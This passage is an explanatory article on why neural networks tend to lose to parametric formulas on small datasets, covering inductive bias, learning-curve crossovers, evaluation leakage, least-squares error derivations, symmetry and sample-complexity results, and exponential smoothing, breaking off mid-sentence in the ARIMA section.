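# Why neural networks lose to parametric models on small datasets, and when they do not

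## Parametric models, neural networks and inductive bias

A parametric model is a formula chosen in advance, with a small, fixed number of constants estimated from data. A neural network is a far more flexible function that passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Its output depends on anywhere from a few hundred to many billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The formula often predicts better when examples are scarce, but the network often does better when they are plentiful. Sales forecasters, option traders, psychologists who model choices and banks that score borrowers have all seen some version of this pattern. They still argue about it, partly because the comparisons behind it vary widely in quality.

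### One price, two models

Suppose an estate agent has records of forty flat sales and wants to predict the price of the next flat from its floor area and its distance from the city centre. A parametric model assumes a formula for the price, such as a fixed amount per square metre minus a fixed amount per kilometre from the centre. Fitting the model means finding the two amounts that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded prices. For a formula this simple, a standard calculation gives them directly.

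The network has a layer of 100 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of area and distance, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The prediction is a weighted sum of the 100 results plus one more offset, which makes 401 adjustable numbers. These can't be calculated directly, so training starts from random values, measures the error on the forty sales, adjusts every number slightly to reduce it, and repeats this thousands of times. With ten times as many adjustable numbers as sales, training can usually continue until the network reproduces every recorded price exactly, including the one that was low because the seller was in a hurry.

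A model fitted to forty flat sales should be judged by how well it predicts the price of the forty-first. Its error on data not used in the fitting is called out-of-sample error, and the usual way to estimate it is to hold back some of the sales, fit the model to the rest and measure its error on the held-back ones. A model that does much better on the sales it was fitted to than on the held-back ones has overfitted. The remedy is regularisation, which covers any penalty or procedure that pulls a fit towards simpler rules. Weight decay, for example, adds a penalty for large weights, and early stopping ends the training once the error on a further held-back batch stops falling. Flat prices vary partly for reasons that the inputs do not capture, and early stopping is crucial in such cases, according to the textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*.

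No model can eliminate all out-of-sample error. Two flats of the same size on the same street can sell for different prices, and their area and location don't predict the difference. Excess error is the out-of-sample error beyond this noise, and it is the only part that can differ between models.

With forty sales, holding out eight for testing gives a score that depends heavily on which eight. The standard remedy is cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data, fits and scores the model on each split, and averages the scores. In simulations, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026, *Crossing the Validation Crisis*) found that averaging 200 random splits gave a score as steady as a single split would with about 5 times as much test data for ridge regression (a linear formula with a penalty on the size of its constants), and about 15 times as much for a more flexible method. Each extra split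 helps less because all the splits reuse the same records, but the benefit shrinks more slowly than a standard approximation had suggested. This matters in practice because more than half of the most heavily used datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples.

### Why examples alone never settle the rule

Infinitely many pricing rules fit any set of sales, whether it has forty or forty million. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough that the rules can be counted. A rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion rules fit these examples, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers.

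Most people say 0 because they favour simple rules, a preference that did not come from the three examples. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980, in words that Gordon and desJardins quote, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples.

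A learner without an inductive bias cannot beat guessing. In one of the "no free lunch" theorems, David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learning method is right on exactly 50% of the cases it has not seen. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real problems resemble that average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that they do not, because real problems share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit much of it.

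A small family of rules protects against overfitting, whichever family it is, but it predicts badly if none of its rules comes close to the true one. In the counting example, the straight-line rules on the 19 numbers form a family of 361, and one of them fits the three examples perfectly and predicts 0. Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of 361 rules, all sharing the same two leading terms of a cubic, and one of those also fits the three examples perfectly but predicts 9. The estate agent's formula does well on forty sales because somebody who knew about flats wrote it. It already contains the information that more space raises the price and distance lowers it, so the sales are needed only to estimate the size of each effect. This gives the formula its sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy.

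Neural networks also have strong inductive biases. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues) measures inductive bias as the information needed to pick out, from a broad set of candidate rules, those that predict well on new data. By that measure, neural networks have far more inductive bias than other flexible models. But a general bias, such as the tendency of deep networks to build complicated functions out of simpler ones, is not specific to flats.

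An inductive bias can favour some shapes without ruling out the others. A formula with two constants excludes every other shape, whereas regularisation only penalises them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fitted three polynomial models to artificial data generated by three rules of differing complexity. The models were a polynomial of order 2, one of order 15, and one of order 15 with a penalty that grew with the order of each term. The penalised model matched or beat the other two at every sample size, so a flexible model need not do worse on small data. The result depends on the penalty favouring the right sort of rule, which is easy to arrange for polynomials of one variable. It is much less obvious what to penalise in a network with 401 weights and two economic inputs.

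### Misspecification, estimation variance and the crossover

Excess error has two sources. Misspecification is the gap between the true rule and the closest rule that the formula can express. If flats in a ring of leafy suburbs cost more than flats closer in or farther out, no choice of the agent's two constants will reproduce that, however many sales there are. Estimation variance is the error that arises because the fit depends on which sample was drawn. A different forty sales would shift the two constants a little but might shift the network's predictions a lot, especially for kinds of flat that are rare in the sample. Estimation variance normally shrinks as sales accumulate.

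Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat wrote in 1992, in a passage that *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reprints, that too small a network misses the true rule, while one with very many weights risks a large variance. But *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) reports tests on a variety of datasets in which both bias and variance could fall as networks grew wider. The number of weights is therefore a poor explanation of why a network loses to a parametric model. A better one is that a network relies mostly on the data to choose among the rules it can express, and a few dozen examples cannot narrow the choice much.

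A learning curve plots out-of-sample error against the number of training examples. A parametric model's curve typically drops fast and then flattens at a level set by the noise and the model's misspecification. A neural network's curve starts higher and keeps falling for longer. The crossover is the number of training examples at which the two curves meet. If the parametric model is exactly right, there may be no crossover, since the network can at best match its error.

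Crossovers are common, and they also occur between models that are not neural networks. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) compared logistic regression, a parametric formula for yes-or-no outcomes, with decision trees, a flexible method that splits the data using a series of yes-or-no questions. Logistic regression was better on smaller training sets and trees on larger ones, often within the same domain. According to a review, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), their curves crossed in 15 of the 36 datasets, and in an earlier comparison of two simple classifiers, the curves crossed in 7 of 15.

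Real learning curves are also less regular than textbook ones. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) collected learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets in *LCDB 1.1* and found that about 14% of the curves either got worse somewhere as data were added or broke the expected pattern of diminishing returns. The share was 28% for a standard neural network and 5% for logistic regression. A network that is behind at 500 examples and ahead at 1,000 could in principle be behind again at 1,500, which a comparison at a single size would not show.

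None of this gives a row count below which a dataset is "small". Forty sales are plenty for estimating two constants but far too few for a formula with thirty inputs, which would suffer from estimation variance just as a network does. Viering and Loog cite several theoretical results in which the ratio of inputs to examples is what matters. Noise matters too. Perlich and colleagues found that how easily signal separates from noise in a dataset predicted surprisingly well which method would eventually perform best, and flexible trees tended to win where the separation was clean. The third factor is the complexity of the true rule. If price rises in a straight line with area, extra flexibility does not help, however many sales there are.

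### Trained from scratch, hybrid, pretrained

The 401-weight network in the example is trained from scratch, meaning that its designer starts from random weights and fits it only to the dataset at hand. The claim that networks lose to formulas on small datasets applies mainly to networks trained this way.

A hybrid model keeps part of a parametric formula and lets a network supply the rest. The agent could keep the two-constant rule and train a network only to correct its errors, such as those in the leafy suburbs. With strong enough regularisation, the network's correction stays near zero until the sales data support a larger one.

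Developers fit a pretrained network to many other datasets, real or synthetic, before applying it to the new one. Those earlier datasets supply the inductive bias that the forty sales cannot. In zero-shot use, the network's weights stay unchanged, and it takes the forty sales as part of its input and returns a price for the next flat. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 tables and listed pretrained networks separately from those trained from scratch. The pretrained networks dominated on the smaller tables, even without tuning. Those tables still had at least 500 training rows, far more than many of the datasets on which formulas have beaten networks.

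### What a fair comparison needs

Both models need equally careful tuning. A network has many settings that training does not fix, such as its width, the strength of its penalties and when to stop training, and careless choices can hurt its performance more than the small sample does. Erickson and colleagues tried one default configuration and 200 random ones for nearly every tunable model, and chose among them by cross-validation inside the training data. They also ran more repetitions on small datasets, where chance affects the results more. The parametric model's formula needs equal care, because someone has to choose which inputs to include and in what form. Eve and colleagues treat all such tuning as part of the method under test, which is sensible as long as the tuning uses only training data.

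Leakage occurs when information from the test data enters the fitting, which makes the measured error too low. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Their case study was civil war prediction, where political scientists had come to believe that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression. Every paper in the review that claimed this contained leakage, and the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

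Leakage can change which model scores higher, because it raises some models' scores more than others. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) introduced five kinds of leakage on purpose and measured the effect on AUC, the chance (here in percentage points) that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised the AUC of random forests, a flexible method built from many trees, by 2.55 points and that of logistic regression by only 0.65. Choosing the input variables with the test rows included added about 2.5 points for logistic regression but only 0.74 for random forests. The study tested no neural networks, but a model that can reproduce its training data exactly could also benefit from duplicates. The remedy for all methods is to split the data first, then carry out every step that depends on data on the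 training part alone. For data with dates, the test period also has to come after the training period, so that the model is not fitted to future data.

Pretrained networks are harder to evaluate because their pretraining data may include the test data. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, searched the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model adapted to read tables as text, and found test examples there word for word. On one affected dataset, about women's participation in the labour force, the model had 99.6% accuracy, one of its best results. Gorla and Puduppully also compared the model with always guessing the most common answer, a check that five earlier papers on such models had left out. The model did no better than this on 65 of 165 datasets.

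A comparison between a network and a parametric model has to vary the sample size. If a network loses on 200 examples and the experiment tests no other size, the cause could equally be too little data, a parametric formula that happens to be right, or a badly tuned network. A more informative experiment fits both models to increasingly large subsets of a large dataset and scores them all on held-out test data. Viering and Loog add that each subset needs its own tuning, because the best settings can depend strongly on the number of examples. The largest subset also has to be big enough to show whether the learning curves cross. One earlier study concluded that they do not, but Perlich and colleagues doubted this because its datasets may have been too small to reach the crossing point.

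## Learning a known rule from few examples

When a network loses to a parametric model on real data, it is hard to separate each model's misspecification error from its estimation variance, because nobody knows the true rule. With artificial data we can separate them, because we choose the rule. For the simplest models, a short calculation gives the whole learning curve without any experiment.

### The price of a coefficient

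Suppose an outcome equals a weighted sum of p inputs plus random noise of variance σ², and the inputs follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. A modeller estimates the weights, or coefficients, from n examples by least squares. The estimates are right on average, but noise in the sample causes errors in each of them. If X is the table of training inputs, with one row per example, these errors have the covariance matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the errors, and its other entries are the covariances between them.

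New inputs come from the same distribution, with covariance matrix Σ. The squared error that the coefficients cause on a new example is therefore, on average, σ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹. For Gaussian inputs, (XᵀX)⁻¹ averages out at Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1) over all the training sets that could have arisen. Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel to leave a diagonal of p ones, so

excess error = σ²p / (n − p − 1).

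With plenty of examples, each coefficient costs about σ²/n, whether or not it matters to the outcome. The cost soars as p approaches n. (The formula needs n to exceed p + 1, and models with more coefficients than examples behave differently.)

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give this derivation together with its counterpart for a model that leaves something out. Let b² be the variance of the part of the true rule that the model's inputs cannot reproduce. With Gaussian inputs this part is independent of the inputs that the model keeps, so it acts on the fit exactly like extra noise, and σ² becomes σ² + b². It is also missing from every prediction, which adds b² outright:

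excess error = b² + (σ² + b²)p / (n − p − 1).

The b² standing alone is the misspecification.

Now take a true rule with 30 independent inputs, each with variance 1, and noise of variance 1. Three of the coefficients are large. The other 27 are small, and together they carry b² = 0.1. One modeller fits all 30, and another fits only the three large ones. Their excess errors are:

| Examples | 3 coefficients | 30 coefficients |
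|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.21 | 7.50 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 301 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

Although the full model has exactly the right form and the small model does not, the small model is the better choice below 301 examples. At 50 examples, its excess error is about a ninth of the full model's.

The crossover comes at 301 examples because that is where the variance of each coefficient's estimate in the full model equals the average squared size of the 27 small coefficients. The variance is σ²/(n − 31), which is 1/270 at n = 301, and the average squared size is 0.1/27, which is also 1/270. With more examples, including the small coefficients as a group improves predictions. At 50 examples, a typical small coefficient is 0.06 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.23, so including them mostly adds noise. In general, the crossover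 comes at p + 1 + σ²k/b² examples, where p is the number of coefficients in the full model, k is the number omitted from the smaller model, and b² is the sum of the omitted coefficients' squares. Halving b² roughly doubles the crossover, and noisier data also raise it.

Sudjianto and Burakov checked the formulas by simulation, drawing 20,000 training sets for each sample size. With five inputs, of which the smaller model kept three, the formulas predicted a crossover at 38.5 examples, and the simulated errors followed the predicted curves closely. The errors no longer matched the formulas when the inputs were not Gaussian. With heavy-tailed inputs, where extreme values are more common, the five-coefficient model's error was 35% above the formula at 12 examples and still 7% above it at 95. Evenly spread inputs gave errors about 10% below the formula at 12 examples. According to *Exact minimax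 risk for linear least squares* (2019), Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest kind for estimating a linear rule. Quantities such as incomes and share returns have heavy tails, so the table above probably makes the full model look better at small n than it would be on real data.

The "inputs" in these formulas can be any fixed features, including the internal features of a frozen pretrained network. Sudjianto and Burakov also tried this on real text, using 64,000 credit card complaints to predict whether a complaint would end in a payment to the customer. A logistic regression on the frozen features of a small language model had a mean squared error of 0.121 on its probabilities. When the language model was trained as well, the error fell to 0.119. This is consistent with b² being worth recovering when the sample is large, but they tested only one sample size, so the result doesn't show where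 a crossover would occur.

### Rules that are merely smooth

Adding an input to a linear rule adds only one coefficient to estimate. A modeller who assumes only that the rule is smooth needs many more examples for each added input. Smoothness, s, is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the rule before the result becomes unbounded, so s = 2 rules out jumps and sharp corners.

Suppose all d inputs run from 0 to 1, and the modeller estimates the rule at a point from the examples within a distance h of it. Over so short a distance a suitable local fit misses a rule of smoothness s by about hˢ, which contributes h²ˢ to the squared error. The neighbourhood contains about n·hᵈ examples, so noise contributes about 1/(n·hᵈ). A narrower neighbourhood reduces the miss but leaves fewer examples to average over. The best compromise makes the two contributions equal, and the error is then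 proportional to

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

*Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) credits Stone (1982) with the result that no method can guarantee a faster rate for every rule of that smoothness. Suitably designed networks reach the same rate but do not beat it without further assumptions.

Because d is in the exponent, the error shrinks more slowly as the number of inputs grows, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. With ten inputs, a neighbourhood that spans half the range of each input contains only 1 in 1,024 examples if they are evenly spread, and half the range is hardly local. For s = 2 and d = 10 the error shrinks as n^(−2/7), so halving it takes about 11 times as many examples, compared with about twice as many for a parametric model with no misspecification. With a single input the smooth estimate needs 2.4 times as many, and with 30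 inputs about 360 times as many.

Many rules have structure beyond smoothness. For example, the price of a flat might be the sum of ten curves of unknown shape, each depending on one input. In Schmidt-Hieber (2017), *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, the true rule is a chain of functions, each feeding the next, and each component depends on only a few variables. The main theorem bounds the error of a suitable network by the rate for the piece that is slowest to learn, n^(−2s/(2s+t)), where t is the number of variables that piece depends on and s is its smoothness, adjusted for any roughness in the pieces that follow it. The exponent does not depend on the total number of inputs. For the ten additive curves with s = 2, t is 1, and halving the error takes about 2.4 times the data instead of 11.

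Some other flexible methods lack this advantage. Schmidt-Hieber compared networks with wavelet estimators, which build a rule out of fixed, localised waves, on rules that apply one unknown curve to the sum of all the inputs. The network achieved the rate of a one-input problem, while the wavelet estimators could do no better than the slow rate with all d inputs in the exponent.

This escape is less useful for small datasets than it looks. The theorem covers networks in which most weights are zero and the number of non-zero weights suits the sample size. It also assumes that training comes close to the best possible fit, and Schmidt-Hieber left open whether the usual training methods do. A rate describes only how fast the error falls, so two methods with the same rate can differ greatly at n = 200. The bound also includes a factor of up to the cube of log n, which is about 330 at 1,000 examples,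 though part of it is likely an artefact of the proof. Schmidt-Hieber remarks that networks may combine fast rates with "large constants or remainder terms which spoil the results for small samples". A formula that already fixes the shapes of the ten curves does not have these constants.

### What a built-in symmetry is worth

A formula also specifies which input features are irrelevant. Network architectures differ in how much of this they specify in advance, and theorists have worked out how that difference affects the number of training examples needed.

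In one classification task, each input is a list of d numbers that are all zero except one, which is either 1 or −1. The label is "yes" if the nonzero entry is 1 and "no" if it is −1. A person would learn this rule from three or four lists. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that a fully connected network, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below, mislabels at least a quarter of new lists if it trains on fewer than d/2 lists.

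This is because standard training is unaffected by rotations of the inputs. The starting weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction. If all the inputs are rotated, rotating the first layer's weights to match leaves every weighted sum unchanged, and each step of gradient descent preserves the match. The trained network must therefore make the same predictions, on average, on the rotated data as on the original, so its predictions can depend only on the lengths of the input lists and the angles between them. A new list whose nonzero entry is in a position that never came up in training is at right angles to every training list, whether the entry is 1 or −1. The network cannot distinguish the two cases, so it is wrong half the time on such lists, which make up at least half of new lists.

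Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, had already used rotations to compare methods when most inputs are useless. He considered problems in which the label depends only on whether one particular input exceeds a threshold. He proved that, for any rotation-blind method, some problem of this form requires a number of examples at least proportional to the total number of inputs. The proof starts from a standard result that among all rules that divide the inputs by a flat boundary, at least one requires that many examples under some distribution of inputs. Ng then rotated this hard problem until its boundary depended on the first input alone. A rotation-blind method performs identically on the original and rotated problems, so it needs just as many examples for the rotated one.

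Logistic regression with an L1 penalty is not rotationally invariant. The penalty is on the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients, and it drives many of them to exactly zero. The number of examples the model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. Ng compared it with logistic regression under an L2 penalty, on the sum of squared coefficients, which is rotationally invariant. With 100 examples and a single relevant input, the L1 version kept a very low error even with 1,000 inputs, while the L2 version approached the 50% error of random guessing. Both models had the same formula and number of coefficients and differed only in the penalty. The L1 penalty suited this problem because almost all the inputs were irrelevant.

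Ng's theorem shows that every rotation-blind method has a problem it finds hard, but that problem may differ between methods. Li and colleagues found a single problem that is hard for all of them. The inputs are 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the sum of the squares of the first d is greater than that of the last d. Any rotation-blind method needs on the order of d² examples to get its error below a fixed level. A two-layer convolutional network, which slides one small set of weights along the inputs and pools the results, needs a number of examples that does not depend on d.

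The proof is a counting argument. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so a rotation-blind method that can learn this rule can also learn every rotated version of it, and only the labels can show which version is the true one. There are d(d − 1)/2 independent rotations, one for each pair of axes, and the number of rotated rules that clearly differ from one another grows exponentially in that figure. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so identifying the true rule takes on the order of d² labels. The convolutional network can total the squares in each half of the list in its first layer, so training only has to learn how to weigh the two totals.

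Li and colleagues also give a bound with explicit constants. In this case, the outcome is a weighted sum of the squares of d Gaussian inputs, with unknown weights. To guarantee at most half the squared error of always predicting zero, a rotation-blind method needs at least d(d + 3)/4 − 1 examples. For d = 100, that is 2,574 examples, while a convolutional network needs at most 100.

The rotation argument does not apply to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that gives each weight its own step size. A weaker limitation remains, because Adam still treats all the inputs of a fully connected network interchangeably. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with rows of d pixels, two of them white, labelled by whether the white pixels are neighbours or have one pixel between them. When most pixels have never been white in training, reshuffling the unseen ones can turn a neighbouring pair into a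 separated pair without changing the training data. A network that treats pixels interchangeably must therefore give both pairs the same answer. It needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its error to a quarter, while a convolutional network needs a handful.

This theorem's result for convolutional networks applies to the best-fitting network, which gradient descent does not always find. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) removes this limitation by analysing gradient descent itself. It also separates the effects of locality and weight sharing by comparing fully connected networks, networks whose units look at small patches, and convolutional networks, which also reuse the same weights on every patch.

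*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) calculates how much better a linear model predicts when its design includes a symmetry that the true rule has. The gain depends on the number of examples and on how many dimensions of candidate rules the symmetry excludes. This fits the least-squares arithmetic, because each excluded dimension is one fewer coefficient to estimate. Excluding these dimensions adds no misspecification if the symmetry holds, but adds a b² like any other wrong assumption if it does not. An exact symmetry is not always necessary. For networks with one hidden layer, *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) found that some forms of weight sharing that respect no symmetry can give guarantees similar to those that do. It also found that small filters help a network to generalise but limit the rules it can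 express.

### Counting the examples

Dagès, Cohen and Bruckstein (2023), in *A model is worth tens of thousands of examples*, measured how much data a network needs to match a formula that is already known. In their first experiment, each signal was 32 numbers, with neighbouring numbers strongly correlated. A known process blurred the signal and added a little noise, and the task was to recover the original. When the correlations, the blur and the noise level are all known, a formula called the Wiener filter gives the best possible recovery without any training examples. Its mean squared error, summed over the 32 numbers, was 1.743, compared with about 32 for always answering zero.

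The competitors were a single layer of weights, which is a linear model, and small convolutional networks with one to three convolutional layers, each followed by a nonlinear function. Dagès and colleagues trained every design 50 times at each of seven learning rates (the size of the training steps) and picked the best runs on separate validation data. The linear model and two of the networks gave these median errors:

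| Training signals | Linear layer | One convolution | Three convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.204 | 12.386 | 20.395 |
| 100 | 2.295 | 3.662 | 4.911 |
| 1,000 | 1.811 | 1.924 | 2.167 |
| 10,000 | 1.751 | 1.799 | 1.869 |
| 100,000 | 1.748 | 1.762 | 1.771 |

No model can get an error below 1.743 here except by luck, so any error above that is excess. Dagès and colleagues concluded that the formula is preferable below about 10,000 examples. The deeper networks did worse at every dataset size because the true rule is linear and extra layers only added variance.

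The least-squares formula comes close to the values in the linear layer's column. Each of the 32 outputs is a separate regression with 33 coefficients (32 weights and an offset), and the noise in all of them adds up to 1.743. The formula gives excess errors of 0.87 at 100 signals, 0.06 at 1,000 and 0.006 at 10,000, compared with measured values of 0.55, 0.07 and 0.008. The linear layer probably did better than the formula at 100 signals because its training stopped after 50 passes through the data, before it had fully fitted the noise.

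The figure of 10,000 needs some care, because the experiment favoured the networks in one way and put them at a disadvantage in another. The learning rate and the best runs were chosen using another 100,000 validation signals, which nobody with ten training signals would have. But the networks had no dropout or similar regularisation, and each ended in a fully connected layer of 1,056 parameters. The correlations and the blur were the same at every position in the signal, so the optimal filter was too, and it had only 32 distinct weights. Even the networks called convolutional did not have this symmetry built into their last layer and had to learn it from examples.

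In the second experiment, the task was to find the radius and centre of a disk in a blurred, noisy image of 201 by 201 pixels. No optimal formula exists for this, so the benchmark was Pointflow, an edge-tracing method that involves no learning, with a mean squared error of 0.66. The networks were AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, all image models. The lowest error among them was 6.5 with 1,000 training images and 1.2 with 10,000. With 100,000 images, a VGG network trained from scratch reached 0.42, so the networks overtook Pointflow somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 images. For the radius alone, several networks were already ahead at 10,000.

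Pretraining on a large collection of photographs helped a little when Dagès and colleagues let the pretrained weights change during training. With 100 images, VGG's error was 69 with pretraining and 215 from scratch, both far above 0.66. When they froze the pretrained weights and trained only a new last layer, none of the three models came near Pointflow, even with 100,000 images. Features from photographs were a poor inductive bias for measuring disks. In a longer version of the study, *A model is worth tens of thousands of examples for estimation* (Dagès, Cohen and Bruckstein, 2024), the networks needed only thousands of examples on classification tasks, where the output is a category instead of a number.

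A physics study measures more cleanly how much one irrelevant quantity reduces a network's performance, because it compares two networks of almost the same size. In *Inferring the Number of Quantum State Transfers with Neural Networks*, Zammit, Apollaro and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of particles that carries the state of a quantum bit from one end to the other. If the chain is not reset between uses, each transfer leaves something behind that alters the next. The network receives the input and output states and must predict which of the first five uses they came from.

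The raw input has six numbers because it consists of two states, each an arrow in three dimensions. The chain's physics stays the same under any rotation about the vertical axis, so the compass direction of the arrows gives no information about the use. Zammit and colleagues therefore trained a second set of networks on four numbers, the height and horizontal length of each arrow. Both sets had the same three hidden layers and training settings, with 3,141 weights per network in the first set and 3,013 in the second.

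With 2,500 examples, a fifth of them held back for validation, the networks on raw inputs were right on 90% of their training examples but only 74% of the validation examples. The networks without the angle were right on 87% and 83%. The raw networks overfitted more, and the 4% difference in weight count is unlikely to explain this.

To reach 90% accuracy on new data, the raw networks needed 24,000 examples and the angle-free ones 6,000. Across the accuracy levels that both reached, the angle-free networks needed four to seven times fewer examples. Their accuracy advantage shrank from 28 percentage points at 500 examples to just under three at 50,000. The angle-free network did better in all 10,000 paired comparisons. However, Zammit and colleagues used the same settings at every sample size, and stronger regularisation might have improved some of the raw networks trained on few examples.

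### Why counting weights overstates the variance

Networks can do better on small datasets than the least-squares formula implies. The formula doesn't apply to a network with 3,000 weights and 2,000 training examples, yet the networks in the physics study got most of the answers right. The formula assumes that the fit uses every coefficient freely, which regularisation, early stopping and small random starting weights all prevent.

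The 30-coefficient example shows how much difference a penalty can make. Suppose the modeller fits all 30 coefficients, then multiplies the 27 small ones by a common factor c between 0 and 1. This adds a squared error of (1 − c)²b², because the estimates are now too small on average, but it cuts their contribution to the variance from 27σ²/(n − 31) to c² times that. The best factor is 0.07 at 50 examples, 0.5 at 301 and 0.78 at 1,000. With it, the full model's excess error falls from 1.58 to 0.25 at 50 examples and from 0.11 to 0.06 at 301. The full model now overtakes the three-coefficient model at 83 examples instead of 301.

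However, the modeller has to know which coefficients are likely to be small, and roughly how small. Cross-validation can estimate the shrinkage factor, but loses some accuracy when there are only 50 examples. A modeller who didn't know which three coefficients mattered would have to shrink all 30, which would make the large ones too small, or use something like the L1 penalty.

A model can also shrink towards another model's predictions instead of towards zero. Sudjianto and Burakov analysed a linear model trained on a blend of real outcomes and the predictions of an imperfect "teacher" model. In their example, with five inputs and 27 examples, training on the outcomes alone gives an excess error of 0.31, and training on the teacher's predictions alone gives 0.40. A blend with 42% weight on the teacher gives 0.20. As examples accumulate, the best weight on a biased teacher falls to zero.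 The same reasoning supports using a flawed formula in a hybrid model when data are scarce.

Effective dimensionality measures how many weights the data determine. Wilson defines it as the sum of λ/(λ + α) over all the directions in which the weights could move, where λ is the curvature of the training error in that direction (how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from the fit) and α is the strength of the regularisation. A direction counts as nearly 1 if the data constrain it firmly, with λ much larger than α, and as nearly 0 if the data barely constrain it, because the regularisation penalty then determines it. If forty sales constrain five directions of the estate agent's 401-weight network firmly (λ = 100α), ten moderately (λ = α) and the rest barely (λ = 0.001α), the effective dimensionality is about 10.

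*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracks a related measure, the Riemannian dimension, in image-recognition networks of increasing size. As the networks grew, this measure fell and their performance on new images kept improving. The Riemannian dimension was about 1,000 times smaller than the VC dimension, a classical measure of flexibility that counts how many points a family of rules can label in every possible way. Similarly, the guarantees that Behboodi and Cesa derived for one-layer networks depend on the size of the filter weights and not on the number of inputs.

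More weights can reduce the number of examples that a network needs. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied a puzzle in which a light bulb depends on a few of many switches, and flipping any one of those few always changes its state. The position of any single switch gives no information about whether the bulb is on. With 100 switches of which three matter, there are 161,700 possible triples. A program that knew the form of the rule could test them all, and in principle would need only about 18 noiseless examples to identify the right one. The networks were trained on about 1,000 examples or more, and many still failed.

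Among the networks, though, wider ones succeeded with fewer examples. Each unit starts with different random weights, and a few happen to start in a good position to pick out the right switches. A wider layer has more of these units. Starting each unit with connections to only a few inputs helped further, and it also makes training sensitive to rotations of the inputs. Edelman and colleagues used both changes in networks trained on 16 real classification tables, and these networks sometimes beat tuned random forests.

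## Short time series and networks trained from scratch

Ten years of monthly sales give a shop 120 numbers for each product, or 115 training examples for a network that forecasts each month from the previous five. These examples carry less information than 115 independent ones would, because they overlap and because customers may have behaved differently in the early years. Forecasters faced this shortage decades before neural networks became practical, and they dealt with it by using formulas with very few parameters.

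### Exponential smoothing and ARIMA

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of the series, ℓ. When a new observation y arrives, the level moves part of the way towards it:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁

Simple exponential smoothing uses the current level as the forecast for every future month. If the level was 100, sales came in at 120 and α, the weight on the latest month, is 0.3, the new level is 106. The month before the latest has a weight of 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. The model has two constants, α and the starting level, and it assumes that the series has no trend or seasonality.

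Holt's method adds a slope, b, which it updates in the same way:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

The forecast h months ahead is ℓₜ + h·bₜ, and the model has four constants: α, β and the two starting values. Few products grow in a straight line forever, so a damped version multiplies the slope by a fifth constant, φ, each month. With φ = 0.9, the total forecast growth never exceeds nine times the current monthly slope.

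For a seasonal series, the Holt-Winters method adds a correction, s, for each month of the year. The forecast becomes ℓₜ + h·bₜ + sₜ₊ₕ₋₁₂ for up to a year ahead. The level equation uses yₜ − sₜ₋₁₂ in place of yₜ, and the corrections have their own update:

sₜ = γ(yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ − bₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)sₜ₋₁₂

The twelve starting corrections sum to zero, so only eleven need to be estimated. With γ, that brings the total to 16 constants for a monthly series. Most of them describe the season, and ten years of data contain only ten Decembers for estimating the December correction.

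ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, starts by replacing the series with its month-to-month changes, zₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁. It then predicts each change from earlier changes and earlier forecast errors, ε. With one of each, the model is

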